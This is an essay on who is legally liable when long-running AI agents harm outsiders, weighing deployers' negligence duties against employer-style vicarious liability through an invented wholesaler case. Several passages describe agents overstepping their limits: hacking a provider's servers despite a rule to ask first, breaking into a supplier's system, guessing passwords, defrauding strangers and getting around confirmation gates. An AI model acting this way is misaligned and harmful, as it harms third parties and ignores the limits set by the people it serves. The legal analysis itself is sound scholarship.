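# The duty to supervise long-running AI agents: what deployers owe and when responsibility shifts

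## Long-running agents and the legal ideas that apply to them

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database, sending an email, running code or paying a bill. Businesses and individuals now start agents that run for hours or days on a single instruction. When such an agent harms an outsider, by draining the wrong account or publishing private records, a court has to decide which person or company pays. Much of the argument concerns the deployer, the business or person who put the agent to work, gave it access and set its limits. The deployer usually did not build the agent or choose the harmful act, but is often the only one able to watch that particular job.

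In an invented example, a wholesaler puts an agent in charge of reordering its stock for a month. On the first morning, the stock manager types an instruction to keep the warehouse supplied, buy from the usual suppliers and stay within the budget. The agent gets a company payment card, an email account for writing to suppliers and access to the stock database. The manager then turns to other work.

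### How the agent works

The agent is built around a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. The model cannot buy anything by itself. A second program, often called a scaffold, gives it the manager's instruction and a list of available tools, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

The agent then works in a loop. The model reads the goal and drafts a plan, perhaps to find every item with less than two weeks' supply and reorder it. It writes a tool call, a short formatted request such as a query to the stock database. The scaffold runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model reads. The model uses the stock figures to pick the next step, say an email asking the rice supplier for a price. The scaffold adds the supplier's reply to the text, the model calls the payment tool, and the loop starts again. A job like restocking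 has no natural end, so the loop continues until the wholesaler switches the agent off.

An agent's tools determine how much harm it can do. A model that misreads a stock figure produces only a wrong sentence, but if it can also use a payment card, it might order forty pallets of rice by mistake. The deployer has some control over the agent's use of tools because requests normally pass through the scaffold. Software in the scaffold can record each request in an interaction log, refuse it, or hold it at a confirmation gate until a person approves, though recorded incidents show that agents have sometimes found ways around such gates.

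### What changes over days and weeks

A person who uses a chatbot reads each answer before acting on it. Some agents similarly stop for approval at every step, but a long-running agent usually does not, because it is meant to work unattended. The manager's one instruction can therefore lead to many actions that nobody approves individually. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment in which the company gave an agent an unlocked computer, an email address, a bank account, a virtual payment card and the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The agent made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours, a pace that would come to about 34,000 in a month. A restocking agent would be less active at times, but even a tenth of that rate is more than a hundred actions a day.

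Agents can also finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago. The nonprofit METR measures this as a "time horizon." Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, such as half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

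This figure describes how hard a task an agent can complete, and METR warns that it does not measure how long an agent can act on its own. An agent may finish a week's work in far less than a week, or run for a month and do the job badly. The tests also favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and ordinary work is messier. At OpenAI, agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Restocking falls between tidy and messy work, because counting tins is easy to check but somebody also has to judge whether a sudden run on tomatoes is a trend or a typing error. METR's November update found models weaker at judgement than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

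The text that steers the agent keeps changing as it works. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a month of database queries and supplier emails may far exceed that limit, so scaffolds drop older material or replace it with a summary. A rule that the manager typed on the first morning, such as to ask before using a new supplier, may remain in the third week only as a paraphrase. By then it sits among thousands of lines that the manager never saw, many of them written by outsiders, because the model also reads every supplier's email.

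Some agents may take on work that nobody assigned them. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for its coding agent, Codex. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, the agent would keep running until someone put it to sleep and would create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions.

The wholesaler's agent also works nights and weekends, when nobody may be available to approve its actions. In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, gathered more than twenty people from the country's legal community, including some who worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss who should pay when agents cause harm. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out their discussions and includes an invented case about Alice, who uses an agent for daily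 errands and has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her card details is down, so the agent hacks into the provider's servers to get them, exposing other customers' documents. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. Alice's rule was sensible, but it depended on her being awake. According to its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as something to ask her about, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

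### Why nobody can sue the agent

A lawsuit needs a defendant that the law recognises as a person, either a human being or a body with its own legal status, such as a company. An AI agent is neither, and it owns nothing. The card in the wholesaler's case draws on the wholesaler's money. Even if a court ruled against the agent, the injured supplier could not collect, because the agent has no bank account or insurer.

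Some writers have proposed that legislatures give agents legal status. Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons have existed for about two thousand years and include Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, rivers and companies. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without any legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human in the responsible position. On this argument, personhood alone would not give an injured supplier anybody to hold to account.

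Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, for a person authorised to act on another's behalf. IMDA's group briefly considered whether the rules about such agents could make a deployer answerable for what an AI agent did, on the ground that the deployer had authorised it, but chose to concentrate on contract and negligence. The group thought that when an AI agent follows its instructions, existing doctrines can "look through" it to whoever gave them. Difficulties arise with a departure, meaning any action outside the agent's instructions or permissions, because there may be no human intention behind it.

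### Who controls what

An injured person must therefore seek redress from the many people and companies involved with the agent. IMDA's group sorted them by what each can control. The table applies the main categories to the wholesaler.

| Actor | In the wholesaler's case | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose model the agent uses | Training, safety testing, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
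| Agent builder (IMDA's "system provider") | The software firm that sells the purchasing agent | The scaffold, standing instructions, choice of tools, features for approval and monitoring | How the wholesaler uses the agent, and the quality of its data |
| Tool provider | The makers of the payment and email connections | How the tool works, who may use it, how often and with what security | When the agent calls the tool, and why |
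| Deployer | The wholesaler | Permissions to read, change or delete data, extra guardrails, oversight procedures, the choice of job | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| User | The stock manager | The instruction, day-to-day monitoring, approvals | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Suppliers, customers and anyone else the agent harms | Very little, beyond seeking a remedy afterwards | Nearly all of the decisions above |

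These roles can overlap. A wholesaler that built its own agent would also take on the builder's responsibilities. IMDA keeps the word "deployer" for enterprises. Its group preferred to call Alice a user, although some had considered treating her as a deployer because she set the agent's goals and constraints. A private person who gives an agent a job, access and limits does what the wholesaler does, on a smaller scale and probably with less technical knowledge.

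The actor who knows what an agent should do often cannot change the model behind it. The wholesaler knows which orders would be absurd, but only the model developer can change how the model behaves. Members of the group disagreed about how to divide responsibility as a result. Some would expect developers to deal with general risks, such as invented facts or leaked data, and deployers to deal with the risks of their own use. Others replied that developers should do more because they have the most control over the underlying model. The group's working list of possible deployer errors includes putting an agent to the wrong use and failing to monitor or test it periodically.

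### The elements of negligence

Contracts will settle some disputes without any need for negligence law. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods while staff review the purchases only once a week. The company could include in its contracts a right to reverse any purchase within a week. The wholesaler could try the same with its regular suppliers. But a contract ordinarily binds only those who made it, so it doesn't help a stranger whom the agent harms.

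Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it. Its elements are much the same across common-law countries, whose law descends from England's. Suppose a spice importer does not answer the agent's emails in the third week, and the agent breaks into the importer's ordering system to place the order itself. The system goes down for two days and the importer loses sales. To recover damages from the wholesaler, the importer would have to prove each of the following.

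- Duty. The wholesaler owed the importer a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two parties were close enough, and whether some reason of policy points the other way. A regular supplier has a fair case on closeness. People whose data leaked from the importer's system have a weaker one. When IMDA's group considered the firm that supplied Alice's agent, it worried that a duty to such people might amount to a duty to the whole world. Courts in many countries are also slower to find a duty where the only loss is money, which will be true of much of the harm that an office agent can do.

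- Breach. The wholesaler fell below the standard of a reasonable business in its position. Supervision comes in mainly here. The group's general view was that an actor with insufficient safeguards in its own area of control falls short, but members found it hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable.

- Causation. The wholesaler's failure caused the loss. If the manager's fault was to skip the daily log, the importer must show that reading it would have made a difference, and it might not have if the break-in took four minutes on a Sunday night. Alice's case raises a similar difficulty. Her agent's written reasoning suggests that it would have ignored a stricter instruction as well, so a gap in her instructions may not have mattered. The group was wary of leaning on such reasoning, because it does not always reflect what actually produced the action.

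- Recoverable damage. The importer can prove its loss, and the loss is not too remote. Remoteness depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and the exact manner in which it came about generally does not matter. A firm that runs a trading agent may never imagine the agent stealing from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose somebody money.

IMDA's group disagreed about foreseeability. One could argue that the hack in Alice's case was too remote because it was an abnormal escalation from running errands. Some members answered that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk. That answer may be too broad. If knowing that something might go wrong is enough, almost any harm becomes foreseeable and the test no longer limits liability. The group noted that foreseeability would probably remain a problem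 unless someone could name a specific type of harm.

### One's own carelessness and another's wrong

The importer's claim is about what the wholesaler itself did or failed to do. Lawyers call this direct liability. It includes negligent entrustment (handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it) and negligent supervision (careless oversight of someone under one's control). Lawyers can try to adapt both to AI agents.

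Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes an employer liable for an employee's fault even when the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose that one of the wholesaler's delivery drivers carelessly knocks down a cyclist while on a delivery round. The cyclist can recover from the wholesaler even if it hired a driver with a spotless record, trained the driver well and checked the van every morning. The wholesaler is liable because the driver was its employee, the driver was at fault, and the accident happened in the course of the job. Lawyers call the limits of "the job" the scope of employment. American lawyers often call the rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

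In a direct claim, the evidence concerns the manager, including which permissions the agent had, who read the log and how long the company took to react. In a vicarious claim, it concerns what the driver did and what the driver's job was. A wholesaler that was careful is not liable on a direct claim but can still be liable on a vicarious one.

But vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent. The driver committed a legal wrong for which the cyclist could sue him personally, and the employer's liability is added to the driver's. An agent that is not a person cannot commit a legal wrong, so a court can hold the wholesaler vicariously liable only if it is willing to treat the agent's act as if an employee had done it.

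### What must the wholesaler do during that month?

At one extreme, the manager could approve every action before it takes effect, but the wholesaler would then still be doing its own purchasing, in a slow and tiring way. At the other, the manager could check only the card statement at the end of the month. IMDA's group noted that the first approach puts a large burden on users, who have to keep watch because an agent may do something unexpected at any moment, and that this burden grows with every task the agent takes on.

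Between the extremes, the wholesaler must decide how often a person reads the log, which orders need approval, what the agent may do overnight, and who can switch it off and how fast. If the wholesaler is liable only for its own carelessness, a court will judge it largely on those choices. But if it is liable for the agent as it is for its drivers, it may have to pay even if it chose well, and supervision is then worth its cost only to the extent that it prevents harm.

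## The view that deployers owe reasonable care in choosing, equipping and supervising agents

Several legal scholars think courts can hold deployers of AI agents liable for their own carelessness, much as they can a business that gives its chequebook to an unreliable clerk. On this view, a deployer must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, deciding what access to give it and supervising its work. A deployer who has done so does not have to pay if the agent still harms somebody.

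This approach uses existing law. A judge can ask whether the wholesaler was careless without first deciding whether its agent is a product, a service or something like an employee. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, blames much of the demand for new rules on "technological exceptionalism", the habit of assuming that a new technology must upset old law. Doctors also work with uncertain results, and courts don't expect them to save every patient. Courts ask whether they took an unacceptable risk, and Herbosch would ask the same about a deployer's decision to rely on an agent. Even *Acting with AI* (2026), which starts from the claim that existing liability frameworks are breaking down, treats control, authorisation, reliance and foreseeability as relevant, all of which are familiar from tort law.

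Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence at greater length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, although the paper mostly concerns the developers of large general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan argues that the more specialised doctrines developed around particular situations, such as the sale of goods, and that general-purpose models often don't fit them. One of the paper's examples is a developer that runs a second model to catch misuse of the first. Under product liability, a court might have to decide whether the monitoring model was part of the product sold, whereas in negligence it can simply ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable as a whole.

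Suppose the wholesaler's payment card had no limit, nobody read the log for a week and the manager did not know how to switch the agent off. A court could likewise consider these lapses together, even if each might look minor on its own.

Ramakrishnan also worries that stricter rules would discourage activities that largely benefit people who do not pay for them. This argument is stronger for a model that helps with medical research than for one that reorders tinned tomatoes, because the wholesaler keeps most of the benefit of the reordering.

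### Negligent entrustment

American courts take many of their rules on careless delegation from the Restatements, which summarize judge-made law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements. A court may adopt or reject each rule in them.

Under section 308 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people are negligent if they let someone use a thing or carry on an activity under their control when they know or should know that the person is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm. Section 390 applies to anyone, including a seller or giver, who supplies an object for another's use and knows or has reason to know that the recipient's youth, inexperience or a similar trait makes dangerous use likely. It covers only physical harm. The injured person therefore has to prove that the defendant supplied the object, that the recipient was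 unfit to have it, that the defendant knew or had reason to know this, and that the unfitness led to the injury.

In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court held that negligent entrustment could cover someone who had only provided the money for a car. The defendant had paid for her grandnephew's car. According to the evidence, she knew that he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. He was later driving when an accident injured the plaintiff. The wholesaler also supplies the means to do harm by providing a payment card.

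### Negligent hiring, supervision and retention

Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employers and others who act through a human agent are liable to a third party if the harm results from their own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. The third party must show what the employer failed to do, what the employee then did, and how that failure led to the employee's act.

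In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the owners of an apartment complex in Minnesota hired a manager with a criminal record and gave him a passkey. He used it to enter a tenant's apartment and rape her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owners, who had not looked properly into his past. The court said that how thoroughly an employer should check an applicant depends on the risks of the job, so an employer might need to know little about someone who tends the yard but much more about someone who will hold the keys to people's homes.

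The manager in that case was plainly not doing his job when he attacked the tenant. Vicarious liability normally stops at the scope of employment, but an employer's duty to supervise can go further. Section 317 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts deals specifically with employees who are acting outside that scope. The employer must take reasonable care to control them if all of these conditions hold:

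- The employee threatens to harm others intentionally, or creates an unreasonable risk of bodily harm.
- The employee is on the employer's premises, is somewhere that only the job gives a right to enter, or is using the employer's movable property.
- The employer knows or has reason to know that it can control the employee.
- The employer knows or should know that control is necessary and that there is an opportunity to exercise it.

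In *Fletcher v. Baltimore & Potomac Railroad* (1897), workers riding home on a company train regularly threw off pieces of timber to use as firewood, and one piece hit a bystander. Throwing firewood was not part of their job, but the US Supreme Court held that a jury should decide whether the railway had been careless in letting the habit continue. The employer's fault in such a case is tolerating something it knew about, so it matters little that the employee was acting for private reasons.

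AI agents may produce many cases of this kind. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. Only a strained reading of "scope of employment" would make the user vicariously liable for the fraud. A claim that the user was careless would not depend on the scope of employment, but it would need evidence of that carelessness.

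### What a careful deployer would do

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies negligent selection and negligent supervision directly to people who delegate work to AI agents. The cases about human workers suggest four things the wholesaler should get right.

The deployer has to choose a suitable agent. Herbosch considers it generally negligent to use one that is clearly unsuitable for the task, and more diligent to prefer one whose reasoning the deployer can follow. The wholesaler cannot inspect the model, just as the owners in *Ponticas* could not read their manager's mind, but it can make inquiries. It could ask the software firm how the agent has performed on purchasing jobs that lasted weeks, what has gone wrong elsewhere and which uses the firm advises against, then try the agent on a small range of goods with a small budget.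 Some agents also choose other agents to do part of the work. Gabison and Xian would treat a bad choice there as a failure of supervision, since the deployer did not make it.

An agent's access is the closest equivalent to the passkey. A restocking agent needs to read the stock database but probably not to delete records. Its card can have a weekly limit, and its email account can be restricted to approved suppliers. Such limits matter a great deal for an agent that works at night. Reading the logs on any sensible schedule would not have stopped the four-minute break-in at the spice importer, but removing the tool the agent used might have.

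Herbosch describes a range of supervision, from reviewing every output, through checking only the notable ones, to looking at the system's performance in general. How closely a deployer must supervise depends partly on cost, and Herbosch would expect somewhat less of people who oversee repetitive work, because human attention fades. Where close supervision isn't feasible, the negligence inquiry focuses more on the decisions to use the agent and to keep using it. This is likely to be the wholesaler's position, because its agent takes more than a hundred actions a day and most will go unseen. The wholesaler therefore needs good reasons for trusting the agent with that job.

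Finally, the deployer has to react to warning signs. Suppose in the second week the log shows the agent guessing passwords on another supplier's website. If the manager reads this and leaves the agent running with the same access, the wholesaler's position begins to resemble the railway's. The wholesaler would also have less excuse than most employers, because it can suspend an agent in seconds without notice or severance pay.

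Herbosch thinks the duty should grow with what the deployer knows. For a well-informed deployer with a simple system, it may come close to strict liability. A manager might therefore avoid reading the log to limit liability. Ramakrishnan sees a similar danger among developers, who may avoid investigating risks if the results will be used against them in court. The usual legal answer is to hold people to what they *should* have known as well as what they did know. That works tolerably well for an unread log, because a lawyer can point to the entries, but less well for a test that nobody ran, because there are no results to point to.

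### Doctrines built for people

In all these rules, the untrustworthy party is a human. Section 308 uses the term "third person" and section 390 uses "another", so a court that reads them strictly will not find an entrustment when a wholesaler gives a card to a piece of software. An agent is also not young, inexperienced or drunk in the sense used in the cases.

Entrustment fits better when one person gives another control of the agent. A software firm might supply a powerful purchasing agent to a customer, knowing that the customer has no idea how to set spending limits, or the wholesaler might hand the controls to an untrained manager. Ramakrishnan lists "careless entrustments" of dangerous but nondefective models among the harms that negligence law can cover. For the card itself, the wholesaler's opponent would have to argue by analogy or simply say that the wholesaler used a risky machine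 carelessly.

A more serious obstacle to claims of negligent hiring and supervision is that many courts require the employee to have committed a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim could sue. In *Schoff v. Combined Insurance Company of America* (1999), the Iowa Supreme Court refused to hold an employer liable for negligent supervision where the plaintiff could not have sued the employee over the conduct. Because nobody can sue an AI agent, the rule, read literally, would defeat every claim for negligent supervision of one.

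Applying the rule so literally would be odd, because it exists to stop plaintiffs from turning lawful behaviour into a lawsuit by calling it bad supervision. A court could instead ask whether the agent's act would have been a tort if an employee had done it. Under this test, a deployer could be liable for poor supervision if its agent broke into the importer's system, but not if the agent haggled hard over the price of cumin. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar test for developers, who would have to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. But this would extend the law, and a cautious judge may prefer to leave that to the legislature.

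The importer could also plead ordinary negligence instead of relying on the employment doctrines. Someone who leaves a machine running unattended is liable for their own conduct, so a court need not ask whether the machine committed a tort. This route is much easier for physical harm. Herbosch notes that American law recognises a general duty of care towards people whom one puts at risk of physical injury, but no equivalent duty covering every deployer and every kind of loss.

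Section 317 would only partly help the importer. The wholesaler could control the agent, and had reason to after the password guessing. A court might or might not accept an email account and a set of log-ins as the wholesaler's "property", since the rule is meant for movable objects. Two days of lost sales are not a bodily injury, so the importer would also have to show that the agent harmed it intentionally. The break-in looks deliberate, but the crash that followed may not have been. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have an intention in the relevant legal sense, whether or not it is conscious, though others doubt that AI systems have intentions at all. The importer would probably do better with section 7.05, which does not have these conditions.

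### What the wholesaler should have foreseen

Deployers will probably say that they could not have predicted what the agent did. Whether this helps them depends on whether they had to predict a risk of some harm, the type of harm that occurred, or exactly how it came about.

Whether a deployer has breached its duty depends on the risk as it appeared beforehand. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers, though they will owe very different damages. By the same reasoning, a wholesaler that gives an agent unlimited access is as careless in a month when nothing goes wrong as in a month when the agent causes harm.

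The type of harm matters later, when a court decides whether the loss is too remote. American courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can still fail if the injury happened in an unusual way. Abungu lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons plaintiffs lose at this stage, along with an unforeseeable type of injury and a victim outside the zone of foreseeable danger.

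Abungu is most concerned about an earlier stage, when a judge decides whether the defendant owed any duty at all. Most American states consider foreseeability at this stage too, and a judge who requires the harm to have been foreseeable in too much detail can end the case before a jury hears it. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital uses an agent to assign operating rooms, and a heart patient dies after the agent wrongly moves them down the list. In a state such as New York, where the inquiry is very fact-specific, the developer could argue that no one would have anticipated this particular scheduling error.

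Abungu proposes that courts keep the present rules where they already favour injured people, as in Oregon, which in effect presumes foreseeability at the duty stage. Elsewhere, judges would decide duty by broad category, treating any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's autonomous agent as foreseeable. An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with what people intended. States that presume a duty but let policy reasons override it, such as Iowa and Nebraska, would allow the override only in extraordinary cases, for instance where national security is at stake. Breach and proximate cause would remain detailed questions for the jury. The dead patient's family would therefore get to a jury, but the developer could still win by showing that it had built and tested the agent carefully.

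The justification is that developers chose opaque, autonomous systems over simpler models that people can interpret. Abungu argues that they did so because they preferred accuracy and scale, and that they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. This is persuasive up to a point, but for many jobs the only alternative to an opaque agent is no agent. A decision tree, one of the simpler models Abungu mentions, cannot negotiate with a supplier by email.

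The proposal also covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help the importer. Still, part of the reasoning applies to deployers. The wholesaler decided to let an opaque model act for a month without approval, even though it did not design the model. It would be strange if the wholesaler could remove every check and then defend itself by saying the result was surprising. A related 2025 California statute, which Ramakrishnan cites, prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

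Some members of IMDA's group went further and treated unpredictability itself as foreseeable, so almost any harm would meet the test. Under Herbosch's narrower version, the deployer must be able to foresee the category of harm. A deployer can know that a self-driving car may crash or that a diagnostic tool may miss a tumour without knowing when or why.

But Herbosch's argument assumes that AI systems are limited to specific tasks, and Herbosch accepts that the position may change as agents become more autonomous. It has already changed a good deal, because the models behind today's agents can write code, send emails and search for security flaws, whatever job their deployers had in mind. The category of "purchasing errors" is therefore too narrow to cover everything that can go wrong with a purchasing agent.

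It may be better to define the categories by the agent's access than by its job title. A payment card makes wrongful payments foreseeable, and an email account does the same for false statements and leaks. An agent that can run code and reach other companies' websites might interfere with their systems, and a deployer should consider this even if its only aim was to buy more rice. Under this test, the wholesaler could foresee the break-in if it had supplied tools that made one possible, but not every unusual consequence. Deployers could also apply the test in advance by reading the agent's list of permissions.

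### How far existing negligence law reaches

Foreseeability alone does not create a duty to protect people from losing money. American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for pure economic loss (financial loss without injury to the plaintiff's person or property) unless the parties have a special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, but it could not recover from the accountants for negligence because it had no such relationship with them.

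Herbosch regards the lack of an overarching duty of care as a significant challenge in claims against deployers. A doctor owes care to patients and a driver to other road users, and using AI does not remove those duties. A business owes some care to the customers it advises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of Herbosch's examples, a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The passenger had lost only money, but was the airline's customer. A stranger whom an agent harms while carrying out an unrelated task has no such connection to the deployer.

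Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". An agent told to keep an online business profitable might defraud someone, and under existing doctrine the victim would have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless the developer had been. Another of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles the importer's case. An agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself, for which tort law currently offers no remedy. The importer is in a slightly better position because its system went down, so it could argue that the outage was property damage and caused the lost sales.

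Some authority supports closing the gap. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue for a new duty on developers, who make the agent and so are more closely connected to its wrongs than an employer is to an employee's. The case may be an even better precedent against deployers, because the bank had not made its employee either. It had hired someone and then failed to respond to what it knew, much like a wholesaler that ignores a log full of guessed passwords. Without the password guessing, however, the importer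 would have a much weaker claim.

Proving carelessness can also be expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the malfunction alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. This borrows from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that negligence usually causes. The inference is stronger against a developer than against a deployer. If an agent hacks a supplier, that may show somebody was careless, but the fault could lie in the model's training, which the wholesaler had no part in.

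The importer would still have to prove causation by showing that better care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Some American courts relax this standard in medical cases and compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would extend that approach to medical AI, but expects other victims to struggle to prove causation unless courts apply it more widely or legislators shift the burden of proof.

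Courts could make all these changes and still leave some victims without compensation. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose the wholesaler tested its agent, capped the card, restricted the agent's access and read the log every morning, but the agent found an unknown flaw in the email software and used it to reach the importer's system. The wholesaler would have met its duty of care. The importer, which never agreed to deal with an AI agent and had no say in its supervision, would bear the loss unless it had a claim against someone else.

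## The view that deployers should answer for agents as employers do

If a human buyer had broken into the importer's system to place an order, the importer might still have recovered damages from the wholesaler under respondeat superior. Some scholars would apply the same rule to deployers of AI agents, so that even a wholesaler that had taken every reasonable precaution would pay for the break-in.

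### The elements of the claim

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) breaks respondeat superior into three elements: a tort, committed by an employee, in the course of employment.

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, so a cyclist knocked down by a careful delivery driver has no claim against the driver or the driver's employer, the wholesaler. An employer that has to pay can in principle recover the money from the employee.

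The second element separates employees from independent contractors, whose clients usually don't answer for them. American courts mostly look at control. As Russell (2026) explains in *What's the Gig?*, under the Restatement (Third) of Agency a worker is an employee if the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work gets done. The Supreme Court of Canada also considers who provides the equipment, who hires any helpers, and who stands to make or lose money, to decide whether the worker is in business on their own account.

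The third element, scope of employment, requires the tort to be closely enough connected to the job. The employer need not have foreseen the particular act, and may even have forbidden it. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk member of the Coast Guard turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. A federal appeals court held the government liable, whether or not anyone could have predicted that he would turn the wheels, because sailors regularly crossed the dock drunk and damage of this kind was therefore a characteristic risk of running the ship. A similar rule for AI agents would avoid much of the argument about foreseeability that makes negligence claims difficult.

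### Why blameless employers pay

The usual justifications for employer liability begin with control. An employer chooses its staff, gives them their tasks and can change how they work. It also takes the profit, so it seems fair for it to bear the cost of accidents along with fuel and wages. It is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance, and it can spread the expense among its customers through slightly higher prices. An employer that expects to pay for its employees' torts also has a reason to choose, train and monitor them well.

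Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, applied this reasoning to AI by treating AI systems as subordinates and the people behind them as their principals. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that the point about ability to pay is especially important for AI, because a careless driver might have some savings but an AI system is "inherently insolvent". The principal can also decide whether to spend more on equipping and training the system or to pay damages and insurance premiums.

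Huberman also argues from consistency. A business may be liable if it does a task badly itself, so if it owed nothing for the mistakes of an AI agent doing the same task, it could escape liability by automating. Under ordinary employment law, the wholesaler has to allow for the cost of a human buyer's torts. A rule that removed this cost when the wholesaler replaced the buyer with an agent would in effect subsidise the replacement, without making the importer any safer.

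These justifications make an employer liable for only some of what its staff do. In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a children's home liable for sexual abuse by an employee because giving him intimate authority over the children had greatly increased the risk. But the court warned against making employers involuntary insurers for wrongs unconnected with the risks of the enterprise. Huberman would likewise limit a deployer's liability to the characteristic risks of giving an agent its particular task.

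### How the economics differ from negligence

Negligence law already gives deployers some reason to supervise their agents. The economic case for vicarious liability is that this incentive stops before they have supervised enough.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent causes outsiders an average loss of $1,000 a month if nobody reads its log. The figures are invented, and all the losses come from acts that would be torts if an employee had committed them. The stock manager can skim the log every morning, which costs $300 a month in working time and reduces the expected loss to $400. Reading it closely costs $400 and reduces the expected loss to $200. A court can find out whether the manager opened the log each day, but not how closely the manager read it, so it treats anyone who opened it as careful.

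| The manager's choice | Monthly cost of checking | Expected loss to outsiders | Wholesaler's total cost under negligence | Wholesaler's total cost under vicarious liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the log | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Skim it daily | $300 | $400 | $300 | $700 |
| Read it closely every day | $400 | $200 | $400 | $600 |

Under negligence, skimming is the cheapest choice for the wholesaler. It avoids liability, and the remaining $400 of expected loss falls on the importer and other outsiders. (If the court required proof of causation, a wholesaler that ignored the log would owe only the $600 that skimming would have prevented, but skimming would still be cheaper.) Close reading would cost the wholesaler $100 more than skimming and save outsiders $200, but the wholesaler would get none of that saving.

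Under vicarious liability, the wholesaler pays for the remaining losses itself, so it spends the extra $100 to save $200. The court doesn't have to know how the manager reads a log, or even decide how often a reasonable business would read one, because the wholesaler works this out itself to avoid paying for mistakes.

The rule also affects how many agents the wholesaler runs. A second agent, with the same costs and risks, might handle slow-selling goods and bring in $500 a month. Under negligence, the wholesaler pays $300 for skimming and keeps $200, so it runs the agent. But outsiders lose $400 a month, so the agent produces a net loss of $200. Under vicarious liability, the agent would cost the wholesaler $600 a month even with close reading, which is more than it brings in. The wholesaler then either gives up the second agent or finds a safer way to use it, perhaps by letting it recommend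 orders but not place them.

In principle, a court could find that the decision to run the second agent was negligent. To do so, it would need to know what the agent was worth to the wholesaler, what the alternatives were and how much risk remained after proper checks. Courts are better at judging how someone carried on an activity than how much of it they should have done. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites an older observation from agency law that delegation increases risk to the public partly because it lets a business do more. This concern is serious with software because a company that would think hard before hiring a tenth buyer may start a tenth agent in an afternoon.

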